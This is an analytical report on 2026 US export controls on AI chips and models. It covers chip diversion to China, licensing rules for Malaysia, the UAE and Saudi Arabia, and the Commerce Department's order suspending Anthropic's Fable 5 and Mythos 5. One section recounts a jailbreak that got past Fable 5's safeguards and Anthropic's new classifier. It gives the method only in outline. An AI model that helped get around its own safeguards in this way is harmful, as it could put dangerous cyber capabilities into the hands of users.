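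C4ADS looked for chips that physically reached China. It searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. C4ADS also used trade data for 2023 to 2025 to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

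These findings are good evidence that chips are diverted and of the routes they take, but little evidence of how many are diverted. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and it thinks its figures almost certainly understate the total. The method would tend to find public institutions that record what they buy and shippers that describe their goods accurately, but it would probably miss a private company that bought mislabeled servers for cash.

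Criminal cases suggest that the real amount is much larger. Stan reports that earlier in 2026, prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling around $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China. That is about the price of ByteDance's entire planned cluster in Malaysia. In a Singaporean case unrelated to Megaspeed, prosecutors have brought charges over 917 servers that two companies bought between May 2024 and February 2025. Courts have not yet tested most of these claims, but the claims suggest that smuggling is more than a minor supplement to leasing.

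None of these figures measures the share of Chinese developers' computing power that is outside China, but ByteDance's budget allows a rough comparison for one company. ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell to China, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). The Aolani hardware would cost less than a fifth of that. If ByteDance made few of its planned purchases in China, the offshore share would be much higher, and it might be higher still for the most advanced chips, which ByteDance can't legally import.

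### What companies have done since November 19, 2026

According to Bloomberg, Alibaba is relying on increasingly capable chips it designs itself to offset the longer-term effects of the remote access rule, and it expects its AI revenue growth to slow in 2027 and recover by 2028. Alibaba hasn't said how much of its training it can move to those chips or how soon.

The Entity List decision has a narrower effect. Apex can't receive American equipment without a license that BIS will probably refuse, but BIS didn't list Alibaba itself or its other subsidiaries. The listing also doesn't prohibit renting computing power as such. Megaspeed can in principle keep operating the servers it has, although it will have trouble getting American replacement parts. Shipments that didn't previously need a license and were already on their way to the listed companies on November 23 can still arrive until December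 23.

Other tenants and their landlords have until mid-February to decide whether to apply for licenses for existing leases, cut the service to a few racks or look for computing power elsewhere. Aolani faces a similar decision about its next 22,000 chips, which it expects to deploy in early 2027. If its supplier knows that ByteDance will use enough of them to pass the 12 million TPP threshold, the supplier will need a license before shipping them.

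## Where and how American companies build data centers abroad

Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia. Aolani's supplier would need one for the chips that Aolani expects to install there in 2027, even if Aolani had no Chinese customers. Microsoft could import the same racks to a neighboring site without a license because its headquarters is in the United States. The Philippines, Aolani's other planned location, isn't on BIS's list of countries covered by the requirement.

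### The license for five countries

The new requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS picked them because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted to China or another restricted country, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. WilmerHale notes that the requirement applies regardless of how the buyer will use the chips. It covers a Thai hospital that wants a server full of H100s to read X-rays as well as a cloud company with Chinese tenants. It also covers sales within a country, such as a Singaporean bank selling its old AI servers to a Singaporean startup.

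BIS reviews applications case by case. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), it considers how effective the destination country's export controls are and how well that country coordinates enforcement with BIS.

The exclusion for American companies has no limit on quantity. The seller needs no license if the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that receives the goods) or end user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But the exporter must report the transactions to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The first reports were due on December 1, 2026, less than two weeks after the rule took effect, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). BIS has posted reporting instructions, which it warns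 may change.

The obvious argument for the exclusion is that the United States can enforce its laws against an American parent company. Prosecutors can subpoena its records and charge its executives, while a privately owned company in Johor can ignore them unless it needs more American chips. But chips can still be smuggled from a company with an American headquarters, as the charges against Super Micro employees suggest, and regulators can't tell from the location of a company's headquarters who rents its chips.

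### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

The AI Diffusion Rule also favored companies based on where they were headquartered, but it would have limited American companies too. It put the United States and 18 close allies in a top tier, where local and allied companies could receive chips freely. Macau and the D:5 countries were in the bottom tier. Nearly all other countries were in the middle tier, including Malaysia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

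A company that wanted chips in a middle-tier country without applying for a license each time had three main options:

- **Small orders.** A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year. At 15,832 TPP each, that is about 1,700 H100s, or ten GB200 racks.
- **Universal approval.** A cloud company headquartered in the top tier could apply once for approval to build in many countries. It could keep no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
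- **National approval.** A company headquartered in a middle-tier country could apply for approval in one country at a time, under a cap that would have risen to roughly 320,000 H100s over two years.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) says the rule was meant to give large clusters of chips to companies and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association's comments to BIS (SIA, 2025) went through individual provisions to argue that they were complex and impractical. BIS removed the tiers, the small-order allowance and the approval program for data centers when it rescinded the rule.

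The table compares the two rules for a company that wants 100 GB200 racks in Malaysia.

| Company | Under the AI Diffusion Rule | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Universal approval, with at most 7% of its computing power in Malaysia | No license; the seller reports monthly |
| Japanese cloud company | Universal approval, with the same 7% limit | License |
| Malaysian cloud company | License or national approval, after the first ten racks each year | License from the first rack |

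American companies are better off in Malaysia than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule, and Malaysian companies are worse off. Japanese companies there lose the most in relative terms, because the AI Diffusion Rule treated them almost like American companies and the new rule treats them like local ones. In Japan and Germany, by contrast, neither American nor local companies need a destination license.

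### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's license requirement dates to October 2023, when BIS extended its chip controls to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and other countries, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reports. Holland & Knight presents the requirement as new in November 2026, while A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes it as carried over from a rule published in July. The July rule supports A&O Shearman's account.

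In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from country group D:4 to A:5, which consists mostly of close allies. The license requirement normally doesn't apply to A:5 countries, but *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) kept it for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients.

BIS named the UAE in the regulation for the weaker ".b" chips. For the stronger ".a" chips, it only announced that it would "continue enforcing" the requirement, since the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide text was still in the regulations. When BIS deleted that text in November, it had to name the UAE for the stronger chips too, which may be why Holland & Knight counts the requirement as new.

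| Recipient in the UAE | Does it need a license for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No |
| G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| State-owned companies and other private companies | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list |

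The UAE exemption is narrower than the one for Malaysia in two ways. First, the company must be on the list, so an American headquarters isn't enough. Anthropic isn't on it, so its supplier would need a license to ship chips to an Anthropic subsidiary in Abu Dhabi but not to one in Johor. Second, the ultimate consignee and all end users must be approved. If Oracle imported servers for an Emirati bank to run in the bank's own building, the bank would need approval too.

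A company can ask BIS to add it to the list, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) notes that this includes subsidiaries of American AI companies. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS says it will consider the applicant's compliance record, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "undefined" and predicts that some private companies will gain little in the near term. A company that is refused, or doesn't ask, can still apply for an ordinary license. According to A&O Shearman, BIS presumes it will approve such applications for the UAE.

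Approval also doesn't override restrictions on particular users and uses. Microsoft can import as many chips as it likes into Abu Dhabi, but it needs a license to let a Chinese company use chips totaling more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance).

The UAE's new status owed a lot to diplomacy. BIS cited the country's help during Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials lobbied the White House directly after the war started. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42. In January 2025, he and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently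 started. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Companies planning data centers with a life of 15 years have to consider that a later administration could remove the UAE from the favorable list as quickly as this one added it.

### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft is a large cloud operator in the UAE. In 2024 it also invested $1.5 billion in G42, under a security agreement between the two companies with assurances to the US and UAE governments.

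Before July 2026, Microsoft needed export licenses for its sites in the UAE. It said in November 2025 that the Biden administration had allowed it to bring in the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. It said the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in September 2025, as much newer GB300s. Microsoft said it used its chips there to offer its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Such sites can hold copies of valuable model weights.

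In November 2025 the two companies announced 200 megawatts of new data center capacity, which Khazna, a G42 subsidiary, would provide. Under such an arrangement, an Emirati landlord can own the building while an American company imports and runs the chips. Export law mostly applies to the chips, so having a foreign landlord doesn't by itself end the American company's exemption.

### Stargate UAE

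In May 2025, OpenAI, G42, Oracle and several other companies announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. These roles don't establish who owns the chips.

Who owns the chips makes little difference to licensing for now, because G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all on the approved list. Any of them could receive the chips without a license, provided the other end users are also approved. Ownership would matter after April 6, 2027, when G42's approval expires unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The campus could then keep growing if OpenAI or Oracle owned the chips and was their only end user, but if G42 owned them, its suppliers might have to apply for licenses for each new phase.

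In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided it met security and reporting requirements. The July 2026 exemption has no quantity limit. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* describes it as a 270-day preapproval, after which G42 and Core42 must either have become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list.

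BIS did not define "U.S. company" in the July rule. People familiar with the discussions told the Hindustan Times' source that G42 plans to become a U.S. company, with mostly American investors. That would satisfy a test based on ownership, but G42 could still keep its executives in Abu Dhabi and take direction from Sheikh Tahnoon. Incorporating a new parent company in Delaware would be easier and would change even less.

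The definition could also matter outside the UAE. If G42 moved its real headquarters to the United States, its subsidiaries could import chips into Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil under the American exclusion. Selling a majority of its shares to Americans probably wouldn't be enough, because that exclusion depends on where the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

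The exemption also does not clearly cover the whole G42 group. BIS approved American companies along with all their subsidiaries, but for G42 it named only the parent, G42 Cloud Technology and Core42. Khazna could presumably still supply buildings without approval, because a landlord that never receives or uses the chips is neither a consignee nor an end user.

### Humain and Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain, an AI company, in May 2025. The Commerce Department authorized Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent when it authorized G42's purchases, and set similar conditions. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 486 racks, nearly the size of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia.

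The July 2026 change covered only the UAE. Saudi Arabia is still in group D:4, so advanced chips going there need a license, though BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval. The exclusion for American companies doesn't apply because it is part of the five-country requirement. In November 2025, xAI announced plans with Humain for a Saudi data center of more than 500 megawatts. xAI needs a license to receive advanced chips there, but not in Abu Dhabi or Johor.

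A Saudi company starts from a better position than a Malaysian one, because BIS presumes approval for Humain but reviews a Malaysian company's application case by case. Whether this leads to faster or more generous licenses will depend on how BIS handles the applications and what conditions it attaches.

### One Malaysian site with different owners

Suppose a developer has permits, land and electricity for a data center in Johor that would hold 100 GB200 racks and serve only Malaysian and Japanese customers. At the per-rack price of ByteDance's planned cluster, the racks would cost about $500 million.

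If a Malaysian company owns the data center, the server maker needs a license before it ships the racks. BIS will consider the buyer, its customers, and Malaysia's controls on chips leaving the country. The owner has to plan without knowing when the chips will arrive. If it has already borrowed $200 million at 8 percent for the building, a six-month wait costs it $8 million in interest before it has any revenue from the chips.

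No license is needed if a subsidiary of an American cloud company buys the racks, even if the subsidiary is incorporated in Malaysia, employs mostly Malaysians and serves the same customers. For racks shipped in March 2027, the exporter has to report to BIS by April 1.

For a joint venture, the exclusion probably applies if the American partner holds 60 percent and probably doesn't if it holds 40, although a partner that ran the venture under a shareholders' agreement could argue otherwise. If ownership is split evenly, it would be safer for the seller to ask BIS before shipping.

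An American company and its Malaysian partner can split a data center project so that the recipient of the chips has an American parent, however they divide ownership of the building. Their joint venture owns the land, building and power equipment, while the American company buys the server racks through its own subsidiary and operates them. The Malaysian partner still earns rent but gives up the more profitable business of selling computing power.

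It is less clear whether a Malaysian company needs a license if it owns the racks and rents all of them to, say, Amazon. Katten and other law firms summarize the exclusion as applying when either the ultimate consignee or the end user is American, so the Malaysian owner may not need a license if Amazon counts as the end user. But under BIS's older advice on cloud computing, a remote customer never receives the equipment, which suggests that the end user is the company running the servers. The argument for counting Amazon as the end user is stronger if its own staff operate the racks inside the Malaysian company's building. Until BIS settles the point, a local company would be taking a considerable risk by ordering $500 million of hardware on the assumption that it needs no license.

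If the American company sells its racks to a Malaysian company after delivery, the sale is an in-country transfer and needs a license. It is less clear whether selling the shares of the subsidiary that owns the racks would also count as a transfer, because the subsidiary would remain their legal owner. The buyer's lawyers would probably want a written answer from BIS.

### Lenders

Banks finance data centers expecting chips to arrive on time, customers to pay for them, and the hardware to be resalable if the borrower defaults. Dechert warns that the new controls put all three at risk. A late license delays revenue, and the refusal of a license for a major customer can eliminate it.

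Export controls can also make it harder for lenders to resell seized chips. If a lender seizes 100 racks from a bankrupt operator in Johor, an American cloud company can buy them without a license, but most local buyers can't. The lender may have to choose between a few American bidders and a long wait. Shipping the racks elsewhere would require a Malaysian permit and might require an American license, depending on the buyer and destination. Chips lose value quickly as newer models come out, so even a short delay reduces what the lender can recover.

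Katten advises lenders to add export controls to their checks before lending and to make violations an event of default. It also suggests that sponsors of securities backed by data centers consider disclosing the rule to investors. An operator may have to agree not to serve certain customers and to let the lender audit its compliance. These terms matter even for data centers in Europe, where importing the chips needs no destination license, because a new Chinese tenant could create a licensing problem years after the loan.

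There are early signs of more caution in Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reported slower financing deals and said YTL Power, whose group is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, had lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit (about $1.3 billion). That was in the week before BIS announced the rule. Investors were worried mainly about YTL's exposure to Megaspeed, so the fall reflects dependence on one risky tenant more than the cost of licenses.

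### Local cloud companies and non-Chinese developers

Malaysian operators' position has weakened with both Chinese and other customers. Industry participants estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, and the remote access rule now restricts that business. For other customers, local operators compete with American companies that can get the same chips without a license.

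This could matter a lot when a customer wants capacity quickly. Suppose a Korean company asks for 20 racks in Singapore by June. An American cloud company can quote a delivery date based on Nvidia's supply, but a Singaporean one must also allow time for an export license, which it may not get. Even if BIS eventually approves every application, some customers will choose the more certain offer.

Developers from allied countries face the same choice between owning and renting. A French AI company that wants its own cluster in Malaysia needs a license, although the controls target neither France nor the company. It can instead rent from an American cloud company in Malaysia, or buy chips for a site in France or Japan. Dechert advises AI companies to check how much they rely on other companies' computing capacity and who bears the risk under their contracts if a license is late or refused.

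Some people will see this as a benefit, because American cloud companies can watch for diversion and customers that rent from them remain tied to American suppliers. But a government that wants its own AI industry may dislike a rule that requires its companies, but not Amazon, to get permission from the US government.

The effect on Malaysia's economy looks small. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the curbs could lower GDP growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The worst case assumes that data center operations are disrupted for six months and that a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. The economy grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

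Even if the national effect is small, particular companies could still suffer serious losses. If Microsoft builds the data center that a Malaysian company had planned, much of the construction work and electricity demand stays in Malaysia, while the profits from selling computing power go to Microsoft.

### How host governments have replied

Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" and played down the effect, arguing that most large cloud operators in the country are Western. The exclusion should protect many of those operators, so his argument holds better for investment in Malaysia than for Malaysian-owned clouds.

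The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has been less certain about what compliance requires. He said Malaysia would inform all 117 of its approved data center projects once Washington officially explained its requirements. He expected transactions to be simpler where the final customers are American, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*. If BIS takes the same view, local operators could improve their chances by signing American tenants before applying. According to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, Johari also told Reuters that he didn't know how the rules would affect individual companies' financing.

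Malaysia doesn't require a license to import AI chips, so its government has little idea who has them. Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari told Parliament on December 1 that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of importers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said. BIS will soon have much of this information for new shipments, from license applications by local companies and monthly reports on American ones, but it would still have to decide whether to share it with Malaysia.

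Malaysia also plans to make data centers disclose the controlled chips they import and how much electricity they use. A bill on data centers may reach Parliament in 2027. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, warned in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that companies renting out space for other people's servers may not know who ultimately uses them, and that confidentiality agreements cover most other details. Since BIS considers a country's own controls when it reviews license applications, better disclosure could help Malaysian companies get licenses.

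Singapore has asked for something closer to the UAE's treatment. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government knows exactly how advanced chips in Singapore's data centers are used and could facilitate American checks on companies there. Nvidia books about a fifth of its revenue in Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips are used there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Because the new license depends on where the chips go rather than where they are billed, it matters mainly for that 1 percent.

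On November 17, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, agreed to work on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology. They haven't said what form the arrangements would take. A list of approved companies, like the UAE's, would let Singaporean operators compete with American ones on delivery times, and Malaysia would then have good reason to ask for the same.

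## How staff, code and models move between parts of one company

An American cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore can import AI chips without a license because its parent is headquartered in the United States. No exemption that broad covers technology the two companies send each other. An engineer in California who emails a controlled design file to a colleague in the Singapore office is exporting it, even though both work for the same group.

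The group may still not need a license. As with a sale to an outside buyer, that depends on what the file is and where it is going, and much of an AI developer's internal code isn't on the control list. But the group has to check this for every foreign office it shares files with and, inside the United States, for some of its own staff.

### Deemed exports and AI staff

Under the deemed export rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency matters. A researcher who grew up in China and became a Canadian citizen last year therefore counts as Canadian. Green card holders, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign persons, so an employer can't tell from a passport alone whether the rule applies.

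A similar rule applies abroad. If an American developer's London office shows a controlled file to an Indian citizen on a British work visa, BIS treats this as a deemed reexport to India. BIS exempts some of these releases when the person is a permanent employee and the employer meets certain conditions.

Many deemed exports need no license. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, told the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk that the Biden administration generally exempted its emerging-technology controls from the deemed export rules because it was concerned about the effect on business in the United States.

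A release also requires that the person learn something about the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release and that potential access isn't one, so a foreign employee who could open a controlled folder but never does hasn't received a deemed export. Companies still have good reason to lock such folders, because if they gave someone access by mistake, they would have to show that nobody had opened the file.

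The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. A company in California can therefore give a foreign employee in its office a finished program without making a deemed export. Sending the same program to India is an ordinary export.

### Copying a model and using one

An employee who copies a model's weights can keep using the model after leaving the company. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that weights are the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to weights is probably a release under export rules. But companies usually don't need a license to send weights to a foreign office now that BIS has removed the special classification for them.

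An employee who uses a hosted model gets only its answers, and BIS's old advisory opinions on cloud computing suggest that this isn't an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that those opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

Research staff often fall between these two cases. A scientist in London might use an internal tool to retrain a model stored in California, or to inspect its internal calculations. She never gets a copy of the weights, but she learns much more about the model than a customer does. The BIS opinions predate this kind of work and don't settle whether it counts as a release.

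| What a foreign colleague gets | Likely position under the ordinary rules |
|---|---|
| A copy of the source code | An export or deemed export |
| A copy of the weights | An export or deemed export |
| Tools to retrain or inspect a model on the company's servers | Unclear |
| Answers from a hosted model | Not an export |

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took a different view of the last row.

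### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

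At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter meant Anthropic needed a license to export, reexport or transfer either of two AI models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

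The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The New York Times noted that it could stop the company's staff in Canada and the United Kingdom from using the models (cited in Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*).

Anthropic shut off both models for every customer that night, Americans included. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. 

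Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) had already barred Chinese-owned companies, but checking who owns a customer doesn't reveal the nationality of the employee using the service. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that a cloud service controls access through account registration, using details such as an email and IP address. An IP address may suggest that a user is in Ohio, but it doesn't show whether she is Canadian. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

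Customers also had to check for indirect access. Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a company's sales platform or coding tool might send foreign employees' requests to a restricted model without their knowledge, especially if the tool automatically switches to the newest model.

On June 26, Lutnick lifted part of the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 US institutions could use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the exemption covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed restricted, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but not the version built for the public.

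Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Lutnick confirmed this on X (Bove, 2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments in Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

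| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public | A small group of trusted partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Approved US institutions, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From July 1 | The public | Approved US institutions, with talks continuing about other partners |

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

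Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It gave no details of the evidence. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

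David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public defense of the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

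The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners such capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and judge the technical merits later.

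In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected to the process, which it said should be transparent and set by statute.

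Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the report didn't expose any special ability. It is weaker evidence about the safeguards in general, because a trick that unlocks a harmless task might be a step toward unlocking a dangerous one.

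Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department had treated the old safeguards as inadequate, but Anthropic says that researchers at the department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a supply chain blacklist. But on June 26 OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials had wider concerns about such models. Unlike OpenAI, however, Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties.

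Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

### The legal basis and lawyers' doubts

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, the kind of individual notice that Nvidia had received about its chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment for particular parties in China. No previous letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

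The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

Lawyers doubted that these provisions could support so broad an order. Section 744.22 concerns countries such as China and Russia, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence service can open an account through a front company in any country. That argument is fairly strong for anonymous customers but weaker for Anthropic's own employees in London, whose identities the company knows.

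The letter also left unclear what the controlled item was. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter didn't identify one. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone build or use software for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review replies that the letter targeted the models themselves, and that answers nobody has yet requested are at most "potential access", which BIS has said isn't a release.

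The most important doubt was whether using a hosted model is an export. Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because it allows distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, work backward from it to source code.

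Harvard Law Review also argues that Anthropic might have used an exception for widely disseminated software. This argument seems weaker, because Anthropic let the public use the model without distributing the software. It would also be hard to reconcile with the claim that users never receive the model.

Four House members, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters don't need the interagency sign-off that licenses do. His answer fits section 744.22 better than the emerging-technology provision the members had asked about.

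Commerce's authority looks strongest over copies of the weights and weakest over ordinary use of a hosted model. But an order limited to weights would have missed nearly all the users the government was worried about. As Rozenshtein points out, it would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, perhaps including people needed to fix the safeguards.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded Commerce's authority. BIS's remote access rule came five months later. It placed its license requirement on chips and didn't redefine hosted access as an export, so it gives little support to the theory behind the June letter. Kessler nevertheless told Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if developers didn't follow the government's voluntary process for reviewing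 models before release.

### How affiliates pay each other for research

AI groups divide research and ownership among several companies more because of tax law than because of export law. Tax authorities generally require affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge, because a group could otherwise use artificial prices to shift its profits to a low-tax country. Groups therefore write contracts between their own companies, usually of the following kinds.

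| Arrangement | Who owns the results | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Contract research | Usually the company that orders the research | The owner pays the researchers' costs plus a markup |
| License back | The owner, which lets a subsidiary use the technology | The subsidiary pays a royalty |
| Cost sharing | Each participant has rights, often for its own region | Participants split the cost according to expected benefits |

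Suppose a London subsidiary spends £100 million on contract research for its American parent. With a 10 percent markup, it bills the parent £110 million, and Britain taxes the £10 million profit. If the subsidiary also sells the finished model to British customers, it may need to license the model back from the parent and pay a royalty on those sales. Under cost sharing, if an American parent expects 60 percent of the benefits from a $1 billion project and its Irish subsidiary expects 40 percent, the parent would pay $600 million and the subsidiary $400 million. The subsidiary would normally pay extra for any valuable technology the parent had already developed.

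Google DeepMind's British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, does research for other Alphabet companies. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 lists a turnover of £1,325 million, which represented those companies' payments for research and development. Turnover exceeded administrative expenses by about 10 percent in 2023 and 19 percent in 2024, so the payments don't look like a fixed markup on those expenses alone.

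Other Alphabet companies employ DeepMind's entire workforce. In 2023 Google merged its DeepMind and Google Brain research teams, but the British company's directors reported no effect on its operations. Evidently, a research team need not match a single legal company, and one company can employ the team's members while another is paid for their work. This complicates any export rule that refers to a company's "employees".

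DeepMind's structure also existed five years before the export controls on AI chips, so the controls can't explain it. DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* (2018) shows that its 2017 turnover already came from service fees paid by group companies, and DeepMind described similar research services in its 2020 accounts.

When a scientist in London downloads controlled code from California, the code is exported to the United Kingdom, regardless of the company's contracts. Such a transfer is an export whether the parent owns all the rights or shares them, and even if it is royalty-free.

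| Feature | Main source |
|---|---|
| Markups on research costs, and royalties between affiliates | Tax law |
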